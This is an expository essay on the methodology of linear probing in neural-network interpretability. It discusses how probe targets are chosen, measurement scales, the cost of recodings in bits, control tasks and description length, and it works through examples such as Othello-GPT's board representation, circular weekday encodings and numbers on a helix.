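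Criteria of this kind may not lead to familiar variables anyway. *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) examines the demand that an explanation cite causes at the right level of detail. If the causes must also cover every possibility, this demand favours explanations so general that they are nearly vacuous, and very unlike those that scientists give. Franklin-Hall argues that balancing coverage against stability doesn't fix the problem.

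Rice thinks that causal explanation is too narrow a goal, because scientists build models for many other purposes. What they nearly always share is a limited supply of data, mathematical techniques and computing time, which Rice calls the "tyranny of availability". Rice therefore recommends variables that:

- available modelling techniques require
- allow techniques that have worked on similar problems
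- connect with models of other parts or scales of the system
- relate to existing measurements
- need little computation

One of Rice's examples is a model of a disease that spreads among mule deer. Its builders divided the landscape into blocks of 30 by 30 kilometres because the data on deer movement came at that scale. Simulating a year took 3.85 seconds with the averaged variables and 45 hours without them.

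These are good reasons to use a variable, but Rice warns against concluding that the variable is natural. At most, it is the most natural of those the modeller could have used. The warning applies to probes too, because a researcher needs a label for every activation and so tends to choose targets that a dataset or simulator already supplies. Those labels may have nothing to do with how the network computes.

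### What the scale of a target allows

A more modest proposal lets researchers choose any quantity but limits how they may transform it. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four types, according to which transformations of the numbers preserve their meaning.

| Scale | Example | Harmless recodings | Effect on a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | language of a sentence | any one-to-one renaming | classification accuracy stays the same |
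| Ordinal | rating from one to five stars | any increasing function | R² can change |
| Interval | temperature in degrees Celsius | ay + b, with a above 0 | R² stays the same |
| Ratio | length | ay, with a above 0 | R² stays the same |

Allowing only natural variables makes claims about single quantities much more definite. If a target has an interval or ratio scale, the harmless recodings are linear, so they can't turn a nonlinear encoding into a linear one. A researcher who replaces a length with its cube has changed the claim, because the cube is not just another way of writing the length.

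For the other two scales, the type of score has to match the type of target. Numbering the languages 1, 2, 3 and reporting an R² makes no sense, because another numbering would give another result. Star ratings have an order, but the step from one star to two may not be as big as the step from four to five, so an R² for the ratings depends on an arbitrary choice of spacing. It is better to test whether some weighted sum w·h puts the examples in the right order, because the answer stays the same under any recoding of the ratings that preserves their order.

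Stevens's types rule out nonlinear transformations of a given quantity, but they don't determine which quantity to use. The frequency of a musical note in hertz is measured on a ratio scale. Its pitch in semitones is the logarithm of the frequency, up to a scale and a shift, and is measured on an interval scale. Engineers use frequency, and musicians use pitch. Suppose that an activation contains the frequency and that notes are spread evenly over the semitones. The best linear probe for pitch then has an R² of 0.99 if the notes span one octave and 0.75 if they span seven.

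Stevens's types also don't rule out joint recodings, because the types apply to one variable at a time. For example, they don't distinguish "black or white" from "mine or theirs", since both are nominal.

### Familiar targets in networks

Familiarity would have been a poor guide to choosing variables for Othello-GPT. Before 2023, anyone who restricted the targets to familiar variables would probably have listed black, white and empty, as Li and colleagues did, and would have reached the same conclusion that the board representation is nonlinear. Once Nanda had found a linear encoding of mine and theirs, those variables looked natural too, since players think about "my discs" all the time. Both sets of variables then counted as familiar, so the restriction allowed either conclusion about linearity.

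The networks that learned random walks on a grid show the same pattern. Few people would have listed x/t, a coordinate divided by the number of steps so far, as an obvious target, but it is the walker's average velocity in one direction. Because people are good at finding a familiar name for a variable that has already worked, naturalness is a weak test if a researcher applies it only after seeing the probe's score.

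Places on the globe are a harder case because both descriptions were familiar from the start. Geographers use latitude and longitude. A physicist or an engineer may prefer three coordinates measured from the centre of a globe with radius 1:

X = cos(latitude) × cos(longitude)

Y = cos(latitude) × sin(longitude)

Z = sin(latitude)

X points toward the place where the equator meets longitude 0°, Y toward 90° east on the equator, and Z toward the North Pole. The three numbers always satisfy X² + Y² + Z² = 1, so they describe a point on a sphere.

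Latitude is not a linear function of these coordinates. If some weighted sum of X, Y and Z plus a constant gave the latitude everywhere, it would be 0 all along the equator, where Z is 0 and X and Y run around a circle, so the weights of X and Y and the constant would all have to be 0. The formula would then be a multiple of Z, and the multiple would have to be 90°, because the latitude of the North Pole is 90° and Z is 1 there. But at a latitude of 30°, Z is 0.5, so the formula would give 45°.

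If places are spread evenly over the globe, longitudes run from −180° to 180°, and the activation contains only one of the two descriptions, the best linear probes have the following R².

| Target | Activation consists of X, Y and Z | Activation consists of latitude and longitude |
|---|---|---|
| latitude | 0.99 | 1 |
| longitude | 0.56 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 0.56 |
| Z | 1 | 0.99 |

So an activation that consists of one description cannot encode the other exactly linearly, though a wider activation could contain both, as on the disc. The failure for longitude is large, partly because longitude jumps in the middle of the Pacific, just as the angle jumps on the disc.

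The best linear probe for latitude predicts 67.5° × Z, so it places the North Pole at 67.5°, an error of 22.5°. It places London at 52.8°, close to the true 51.5°. Few places lie near the poles, so the errors there hardly affect the R², and a researcher with a dataset of large cities might never notice them.

Over a small area such as a single city, all of these quantities are nearly linear functions of one another, so the choice of coordinates hardly matters. It matters more as the area grows, and Modell's search showed that it can matter even within the United States. A claim that a network encodes location linearly therefore depends on the range of places as well as on the coordinates.

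## Does it help to demand a simple recoding?

One short rule turns "black" and "white" into "mine" and "theirs", whereas a lookup table needs a separate entry for every value. Perhaps this difference matters more than whether the new variable is familiar. On this proposal, a researcher may recode a target in any way, but a more complex recoding carries a larger penalty, and a linear fit counts only if the penalty is small.

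### Counting recodings

The simplest way to measure a recoding's complexity is to count the alternatives it was chosen from. Picking one of K alternatives takes log₂K yes/no answers, or bits. If a target takes 100 values and the researcher may match them to 100 codes in any order, there are 100! possible tables, and picking one takes log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. If the researcher has instead settled in advance on a list of 32 standard functions, such as the cube, picking one takes only 5 bits.

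Deducting log₂K bits corrects for the number of recodings tried. Suppose the activations carry no information about the labels, and a fixed probe assigns probabilities to the possible sets of labels. The probe saves m bits if it gives the actual labels 2^m times their true probability. The chance of saving at least m bits is at most 2^−m, because otherwise the probe's probabilities would add up to more than 1. If a researcher tries K recodings and reports the best one, the bound rises to K × 2^−m. After log₂K bits are deducted, the chance that the remaining saving is at least m bits is again at most 2^−m.

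In Othello, a disc's colour and the player to move have four joint states, so there are 4! = 24 invertible ways to recode them as two new bits. Each new bit must be 1 for exactly two of the four states, because the other bit can distinguish only two states from each other. There are six ways to choose those two states, or three if we ignore swapping 0 and 1: the disc's colour, whose turn it is, and whether the disc is "mine" or "theirs". So there are only three different quantities to probe for, and specifying one takes log₂3, about 1.6 bits.

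The recoding saves more bits on a single board than it takes to describe. Positions in the random games have about 35 discs on average. Linear probes for black and white did little better than guess their colours, which leaves about 35 bits of uncertainty per position. Probes for "mine" and "theirs" remove nearly all of it, and recovering the colours takes one more bit, to specify whose turn it is.

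The researchers would have had a longer list of candidates if they had also considered mixing in other variables, such as the colour of a neighbouring disc. With n yes/no variables there are 2^n states, and the first new bit must be 1 for half of them.

| Yes/no variables recoded together | States | Possible first bits, ignoring swaps of 0 and 1 | Bits needed to name one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
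| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 35 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 6,435 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 300,540,195 | 28.2 |

Picking one recoding from all the yes/no functions of five binary variables would take 32 bits, fewer than the labels "mine" and "theirs" save on one board. With ten variables it would take 1,024 bits.

Demanding a simple recoding works best against lookup tables when the target values never repeat. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, each with a different measurement. As long as the activations differ too, some table fits perfectly, and specifying it takes log₂(10,000!), or about 118,000 bits. Given the list of measurements, specifying which one belongs to which example takes exactly the same number of bits, so the table is no shorter a description than the labels themselves.

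However, a penalty on complexity must be paired with the right measure of fit. Adding 0.0001 times a ten-bit number to the number's last bit incurs little penalty because the formula is short, but it gives a linear probe an R² of 0.997. This recoding fails only if the researcher measures how well the probe's output determines the original number.

### The older dispute about probes

Fitting a linear probe to a recoded target amounts to giving the probe a nonlinear output function, so accounting for the complexity of a recoding is a special case of accounting for the complexity of a probe. Researchers looking for grammar in language models argued from 2019 onward about how to account for probe complexity.

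Hewitt and Liang (2019) started from a version of the triviality objection in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If a representation loses no information, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They therefore compared probes' accuracy on real labels with their accuracy on a control task. The real labels were 45 parts of speech, read from activations of the language model ELMo. In the control task, each word has one random label in all contexts, so a probe can only memorise the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control.

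| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels but differ greatly in how much they can memorise. ELMo's first two layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

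A similar control for recodings would shuffle the target's values, repeat the whole search for a recoding and a linear probe, and subtract the new score from the old one to get the selectivity. If the search covers every invertible recoding, it can always undo the shuffle, so the two scores are equal and the selectivity is zero, whatever the network does. This is the right result for a free choice among 100! tables, but the control is too strict for Othello. A search through all 24 recodings of colour and turn can also undo any shuffle of their four states, so its selectivity would be zero too, even though the recoding takes only 1.6 bits to specify.

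Control tasks remain in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations from the same position in a text, so that a probe cannot beat its control just by detecting the position. All 50 main probes still beat their controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. But accuracy on random labels also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced a trained one. If a network's activations make the identity of each word easy to read, every probe trained on them will have lower selectivity.

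In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued against penalising complexity at all. They defined probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the target. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, so they argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also saw nothing wrong with memorisation, since learning words is part of learning a language. On this view a recoding needs no penalty, because an invertible rule changes neither the information in the target nor that in the activation.

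Pimentel and his co-authors pointed out an awkward consequence of their own view. If different sentences always give different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do, so probing can't reveal anything about the network. Their experiments also showed that information can be present but hard to extract. In theory, the language model BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. Yet the estimates favoured BERT in only five of eleven languages, because probes trained on limited data performed worse than the best possible probe. The paper ends by urging researchers to focus instead on defining "ease of extraction". *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) reported that randomising the labels and randomising the representation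 are equivalent controls. This brought the two camps closer but did not define ease of extraction.

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* that mutual information doesn't account for which classifier the user has. It is the same for two representations that are invertible functions of each other, even if the classes are linearly separable in one and tangled in the other, and the user has only a linear classifier.

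Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a way to charge for complexity and accuracy in the same unit. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a probe and then whatever Bob still needs to correct its predictions:

total length = bits for the probe + sum of −log₂(probability the probe gives each correct label)

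A simple regularity needs only a small probe, while random labels need a large one or many corrections. In a second version, Alice sends the labels in growing batches instead of sending the probe. After each batch, she and the receiver train the same probe on everything sent so far, so a regularity that can be learned from few examples gives a shorter message.

Voita and Titov tried this on the same part-of-speech task. In ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 267 kilobits for the random labels and 163 for the real ones. In the next layer, the description lengths were 470 and 85 kilobits. They also tried ten probe designs on the lowest layer. Eight were more accurate on the random labels, but none gave the random labels a shorter description length.

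This scheme can easily include a recoding, since Alice only has to send it as well. Of the approaches in this dispute, only description length treats simplicity as a matter of degree, measured by the number of bits needed to send the recoding.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined usable information relative to a fixed family of predictors available to the user. It is the drop in uncertainty about the target when the best predictor in the family is given the activation. If the family contains every possible predictor, this is mutual information. If it contains linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, it is R² times the variance of the target. In their example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original but almost none that a reader can use, and decrypting it creates usable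 information. Similarly, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding may contain much information but little that is usable.

This approach allows a recoding without penalty if the family includes the corresponding output function and excludes it otherwise. Flexibility still carries an indirect penalty, because Xu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error grows with it, so a more flexible family needs more data.

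| Approach | Price of choosing freely among 100! tables | Price of choosing freely among the recodings of colour and turn |
|---|---|---|
| Control task with shuffled values | the whole score | the whole score |
| Mutual information | nothing | nothing |
| Description length | 525 bits | 1.6 bits |
| Usable information | nothing if the family allows it | nothing if the family allows it |

### Weekdays on a circle

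Lee and colleagues list several reportedly nonlinear encodings as evidence against the idea that networks store every feature along a line. Three of them are good test cases for requiring recodings to be simple, and the results differ among the three.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. They gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 such prompts right and Llama 3 8B got 29. To find the circle, they trained a linear probe to predict two numbers for day k:

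cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7)

They then replaced the model's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the models do rely on the circle.

If an activation contained only these two numbers, the best linear probe for k, with the days numbered from 1 to 7, would get an R² of 0.66. With the cosine and sine as the target, the R² is 1. Specifying the order of the days around the circle takes at most 8.5 bits, because only 360 arrangements differ by more than a rotation or a reflection, both of which are linear. So the weekdays are linear under a simple recoding, and Engels and colleagues agree that their circle is "linear" in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

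The days don't need a recoding if the researcher treats them as classes. A linear probe can score each day by how far the activation lies from the centre in that day's direction, and the correct day always scores highest.

With only seven values, a good fit is weak evidence. Engels and colleagues reduced each activation to its five main directions of variation (principal components) to avoid overfitting. Even so, if the activation depended only on the day, a linear probe with five weights and a constant would reach an average R² of 5/6 on seven numbers in random order. In their prompts, the activation also depends on how many days to add, which makes a good fit harder to get by chance. The intervention is still stronger evidence than the fit.

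The formula also covers points between the days, which the network may not use. Engels and colleagues saw "very early" and "very late" shift a day toward its neighbours on the circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3° in Llama-3.1-8B, where neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The model seems to have seven separate states, in which case a seven-row table of positions describes the encoding as well as the formula does.

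### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models represent the whole numbers from 0 to 99 when adding them. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and they call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

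Using nine functions to encode 100 numbers is much more compact than using a table. (For whole numbers there are really only eight, because the sine with period 2 is always zero.) Choosing four periods between 2 and 100 takes about 22 bits, compared with 525 for an arbitrary matching.

Recovering these functions from the activation with a linear probe would prove little, though. The models process text from left to right, so the activation at the first number of a sum depends only on that number and the fixed words before it. There are only 100 such activations, each with thousands of entries, so a linear probe can generally fit any list of 100 values to them. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead used the nine functions to construct an activation, inserted it while the model was working on a different sum, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer that matched the inserted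 number.

The table compares the helix with three baselines in one of the models, GPT-J. Each figure is the largest effect in any layer, as a percentage of the largest effect of inserting the actual activation. The principal components and the polynomial (the powers of a up to a⁹) use nine numbers each.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
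| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| is a even or odd? | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix does more than twice as well as a polynomial with the same number of functions, so its success isn't due to flexibility alone. It also passed two checks. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no effect on the answers, and a helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the other 20%, which a lookup table couldn't do because it would have no entries for those numbers.

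Numbers are therefore encoded linearly under a simple recoding, at least for addition and subtraction. The principal components did better than the helix on three of the other tasks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models may represent numbers with additional structure.

### Sequences in an onion

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small networks to read up to nine random symbols, from a set of 30, and repeat them. These networks store everything they have read in a single activation. The natural thing to look for there is the symbol at each position, so they first searched for a separate linear subspace for each position. If a position has such a subspace, replacing its contents with those from another run should change only the symbol at that position in the output.

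When this failed in the smaller networks, they tried pairs of neighbouring symbols as the variables. They then noticed that the networks seemed to store every symbol in the same directions but at a scale that depended on its position, like the layers of an onion. To test this, they replaced a symbol by adding the difference between two learned symbol vectors, scaled by a simple function of position. The table shows the share of interventions that had the predicted effect.

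| Entries in the activation | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single symbols | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, neighbouring pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion, single symbols | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the network with 256 entries, switching from single symbols to pairs raised the success rate from 0.18 to 0.97. This is another joint recoding that makes an encoding look linear, and it is simple, because choosing between two descriptions takes one bit. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of pairs, because the test for pairs changed one symbol at a time, while the test for single symbols changed about half of them.

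For the two smallest networks, simple recodings don't help. To see why, suppose the activation is a single number, h = d₁ + d₂/10, where d₁ and d₂ are random digits, so that 3 and 7 give 3.7. A linear probe predicts d₁ with an R² of 0.99, but it can't predict any recoding of d₂ with an R² above 0.01, because nearly all of the variation in h comes from d₁. Recovering d₂ requires removing the first digit, which is not a linear operation.

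In an ideal onion representation, changing the symbol at one position moves the activation in the same directions as changing the symbol at any other. If a linear probe's output doesn't depend on the symbols at the other positions, it can't depend on the symbol at the position of interest either. So no recoding of a single position's symbol, however complex, is exactly linear.

Recoding the whole sequence does work. If the new target is a sum in which each position contributes the vector for its symbol, scaled for that position, then the target is the activation itself. This recoding is much simpler to specify than a table, since 30 symbol vectors and a scaling rule cover about 20 trillion sequences of nine symbols. But a researcher who wanted to know which symbol came third still has no linear probe for it. A penalty on complexity doesn't rule out this change of target, because the new target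 is simple.

### Simple in which language?

The main objection to measuring the complexity of recodings is that complexity depends on the language of description. In a language with a word for "mine" and no word for "black", "black" is more complicated to express than "mine", just as "green" is complicated for someone who grew up with "grue". By a standard theorem, the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that translates between the languages. But a translator may take thousands of bits, and the recodings in question take only 1.6, 8.5 or 22, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that scale.

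A better defence comes from counting. In any language, fewer than 2²⁰ objects can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. There are about 2⁵²⁵ tables matching 100 numbers to 100 codes, so all but a minuscule fraction of them need long descriptions, whichever language the researcher picks. A researcher who has seen which table fits can always design a language that gives that table a short description, but fixing the language before the experiment prevents this. Voita and Titov's scheme requires something similar, since Alice and Bob must agree on the type of probe before she sends anything.

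Fixing the language early doesn't make the choice less arbitrary, however. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, point out that description length depends on the prior, the probabilities that the researcher assigns to different probes beforehand. One can always "hack" the prior to favour some probes over others. The description length of a recoding depends on a prior in the same way. Counting "mine" and "theirs" as 1.6 bits assumes that the three candidates were equally likely, which few people in 2022 would have thought.

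*Pareto Probing* also considers how to weigh complexity against accuracy. If only simplicity mattered, the best representations would give each word its own entry, or even be random vectors, which beat BERT almost every time. Judging by accuracy alone would reduce probing to building good grammar taggers. The paper recommends plotting accuracy against complexity and comparing the whole curves, because no single weighting is right.

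Description length puts a recoding's complexity and its fit on the same scale, since both are measured in bits, but the verdict then depends on how much data the researcher has. A label with 100 equally likely values carries 6.6 bits. If a 525-bit table of 100 codes lets a linear probe determine each label, the bits saved match the table's length after 79 examples. If the table saves only 0.01 bits per example, this takes 52,500 examples. With enough data, any table for a target with finitely many values will save more bits than it takes to specify if it improves the predictions at all, even though the network hasn't changed. A researcher can avoid this by reporting the length of the recoding next to the fit, but readers then have to judge whether "linear after a 525-bit recoding" still counts as linear.

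The simplest recoding that fits well does not always describe what a network does. For numbers, the simplest choice is no recoding at all. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, using 50 principal components, and got an R² of 0.997, where a list in random order would get about 0.5. Judged by simplicity and fit, the line looks better than the helix. But an R² of 0.997 over this range still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is too large for exact addition. When they added numbers by their positions on the line, fewer than 20% of the sums with answers below 100 were correct, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

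## Does it help to ask which variables the network itself uses?

Familiarity and simplicity are properties of the target alone, so both can favour a description that plays no part in what the network does. Researchers can instead accept a target only if the network has a use for it. One version of this proposal counts a variable if the correct output depends on it, and another counts it if later layers read it from the activation.

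For Othello-GPT, both versions favour "mine" and "theirs" over "black" and "white". They can disagree in other cases, and each allows more than one way to write the target.

### What the task needs

Suppose that disc A, disc B and an empty square lie side by side in a row in Othello, and ignore the rest of the board. The player to move may play on the empty square if A is their own disc and B is the opponent's. The rules treat both players alike, so once we know whose discs these are, their colours don't affect whether the move is legal.

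This fits an ideal that Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe in *Use and usability*, a review of what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". On this ideal, the best representation for a task keeps all the information the task requires and nothing else. Applied strictly, however, the ideal excludes too much. It would rule out the board as a target, although Othello-GPT encodes it. A network needs only the list of legal moves to predict the next legal move, and many different boards have the same list.

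A task also determines only which positions the network has to tell apart, not which variables it should use to do so. Suppose we replace "B is theirs" with "B differs in colour from A". The move is then legal if A is mine and B differs from A. This rule is exactly as short as the original, the new variable is just as natural, and the two descriptions determine each other, so the task gives no reason to prefer either. But "differs" is the exclusive-or of the two owners, so a linear probe can't compute it from them.

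The answer also depends on how we describe the task. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant if the rat's task is to get through the maze, but it may matter if the task is to find food, because a rough wall might be climbable.

### What the next layer can read

A transformer layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activation's entries. Its attention heads pass such sums between tokens, and each of its neurons applies a nonlinear function to one. After the last layer, the network scores each possible next token with a weighted sum. In a 2022 passage that Garg and colleagues quote, Nelson Elhage and others drew the usual conclusion that if a layer represents a feature linearly, a neuron in the next layer can select it in one step.

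The row of discs shows what this is worth. Let a be 0 if disc A is mine and 1 if it is theirs, and define b in the same way for disc B. A single neuron that computes

max(0, b − a)

outputs 1 if the move is legal and 0 otherwise.

If the layer instead stores the two colours and the turn, no single neuron of this kind can separate the legal cases from the illegal ones. In the two legal cases, A is black and B is white with black to move, or A is white and B is black with white to move. In two of the illegal cases, both discs are black with black to move, or both are white with white to move. Within each pair, every variable is "black" once and "white" once, so any weighted sum has the same total over the legal pair as over the illegal pair. It therefore can't be positive in both legal cases and at most zero in both illegal ones. Two neurons are enough, one for each player. Storing owners takes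 one neuron fewer here, but the network could still predict legal moves if it stored colours.

Counting neurons can also separate descriptions that the task does not distinguish. If the variables are "A is theirs" and "B differs from A", one neuron is again enough for this move. But on a real board, B can also be the far end of another line, where B has to be mine and a third disc theirs. B's owner is an exclusive-or of the two stored variables, so one neuron is no longer enough. If the network instead stores the owner of every disc, one neuron is enough for either line.

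### A theorem about linear readers

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) turns the argument from linear reading into a theorem about transformers. It calls a feature "communicable" if the feature has the same value in at least two contexts and a linear map that the network applies, such as the one that produces its output scores, makes the feature available. For the output scores, this means some weighted sum of them equals g(y) in every context, where y is the feature's value and g is some function. According to the theorem, the part of the activation that matters for a communicable feature lies in the same subspace in every context.

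The proof is short. The scores are weighted sums of the activation's entries, so the condition amounts to

w·h = g(y)

for some fixed weights w. Two contexts with the same y therefore have the same w·h, and their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w.

This step holds for any list of numbers, whether or not a network produced it. The substantive assumption is in the premise, which closely resembles the triviality objection's own equation, T(y) = Wh + b. If g gives every value of the feature a different number, then g is an invertible recoding, and a communicable feature is one with a recoding that is exactly linear in the activation. (The definition as written also allows a constant g, so every feature that takes the same value twice qualifies, with all the weights set to zero.) The theorem therefore describes the geometry of features that are linear but doesn't predict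 which ones will be.

The output layer doesn't narrow down the candidates either. A language model has many more tokens than activation entries, so a researcher can normally reproduce any weighted sum of the entries by combining the token scores. Any variable that an ordinary linear probe can recover would then pass the test too. The network itself computes only one weighted sum for each token. Baker and colleagues distinguish information in a format that a system could use from information that it does use.

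Saurez and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence that the reader matters. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours, and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model got about 95% of new problems right, while a separate linear probe for the answer got only about 20%. In some runs with other random starting weights, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. So a network with a nonlinear reader can use a linear format but doesn't have to. The experiment also shows that a network can use information that a linear probe mostly fails to read.

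### Storing linearly and reading linearly

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear storage, in which the activation is a sum of feature vectors, from linear access, in which weighted sums of the activation's entries recover the features. Their bounds show that access can require many more entries than storage. The argument about later layers concerns only access.

The direction that stores a feature can differ from the direction that reads it. Suppose that an activation with two entries stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). These directions are not perpendicular, but two probes still read the features perfectly:

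| | Cat probe, weights (1, −1) | Happy probe, weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the storage vector for cat, (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| Add the storage vector for happy, (1, 1) | 0 | +1 |
| Add the cat probe's own weights, (1, −1) | +2 | −1 |

For linear reading to work, each storage vector must be nearly perpendicular to the probes for the other features, but not necessarily to the other storage vectors. The last row shows the danger of using a probe's weights to edit an activation, since adding the weights of a perfect cat probe also makes the text less "happy".

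Garg and colleagues also consider yes/no features and probes that add a constant and then apply a nonlinear function, as a neuron does. They prove that these changes don't significantly increase the number of features a layer can hold. A single neuron in the next layer therefore has nearly the same limits as a linear probe, which supports using linear probes as a rough model of what one neuron can read.

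### Three criteria for representation

A probe can show that the next layer could read a variable, but not that it does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science for saying that a network's activations represent a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
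- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding proposes separate tests for whether an activation carries information about a property and whether the network uses that information. A probe that succeeds on new inputs establishes the first. To test the second, a researcher changes the activation so that later layers can extract less about the property, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, suppose a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model loses the information that the subject is singular, the split should move toward 50–50. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that the model uses number, because both verbs are singular.

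To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects an activation and checks whether a mistake disappears. Harding imagines a model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation to mark the word as a noun should make the model accept the sentence.

Testing whether a network uses a variable requires knowing how its later layers extract the information, which the weights don't show directly. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers and provisionally assumes that they must be linear. Which stand-ins are plausible is an open problem. An argument that assumes linear stand-ins and concludes that the network uses linear variables would be circular.

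*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to making representation relative to a task, as this account does, because claims about representation then become less general and explain less. The paper also drops the account's criterion of misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

### Editing Othello-GPT's board

Two teams ran experiments on Othello-GPT that come close to Harding's test for use. Both changed the activations to represent different contents for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board.

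Li and colleagues used their nonlinear probe, which classifies each square as black, white or empty. They adjusted an activation at the latest move by gradient descent to make the probe more confident in a square's new contents. They then let the network compute the next layer, edited that activation too, and continued to the last layer. They tested this on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't.

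Nanda and colleagues instead used their linear probe, which classifies each square as mine, yours or empty. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activation in every layer. They ran 1,000 test cases and also tried erasing discs by adding the "empty" direction.

Both teams scored the edits the same way. If the altered board has N legal moves, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it. Each wrong move therefore counts twice, so a score of 0.10 means about one wrong move per 20 positions.

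| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, nonlinear black/white/empty probe, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Same edit, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc, add a mine or yours direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, nonlinear probe (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Erase a disc, add the empty direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

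The edits worked on unreachable boards, so they probably did not just move the network toward positions it had memorized in training. The network uses the information that both probes read.

When Li and colleagues made a single edit in one example, the probe read the old colour again one layer later, but the new colour persisted when they repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that their edits had to cover enough layers. So if an edit to one layer has no effect, the network may still use the variable, because later layers can recover its old value from elsewhere.

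The network also uses a variable that the task alone wouldn't suggest. Legal moves depend on the current board, not on which discs the last move flipped. Linear probes detected which discs had just flipped, and when Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the errors measured against the board with that flip undone fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The network version of the proposal would include this variable, which the task version would exclude.

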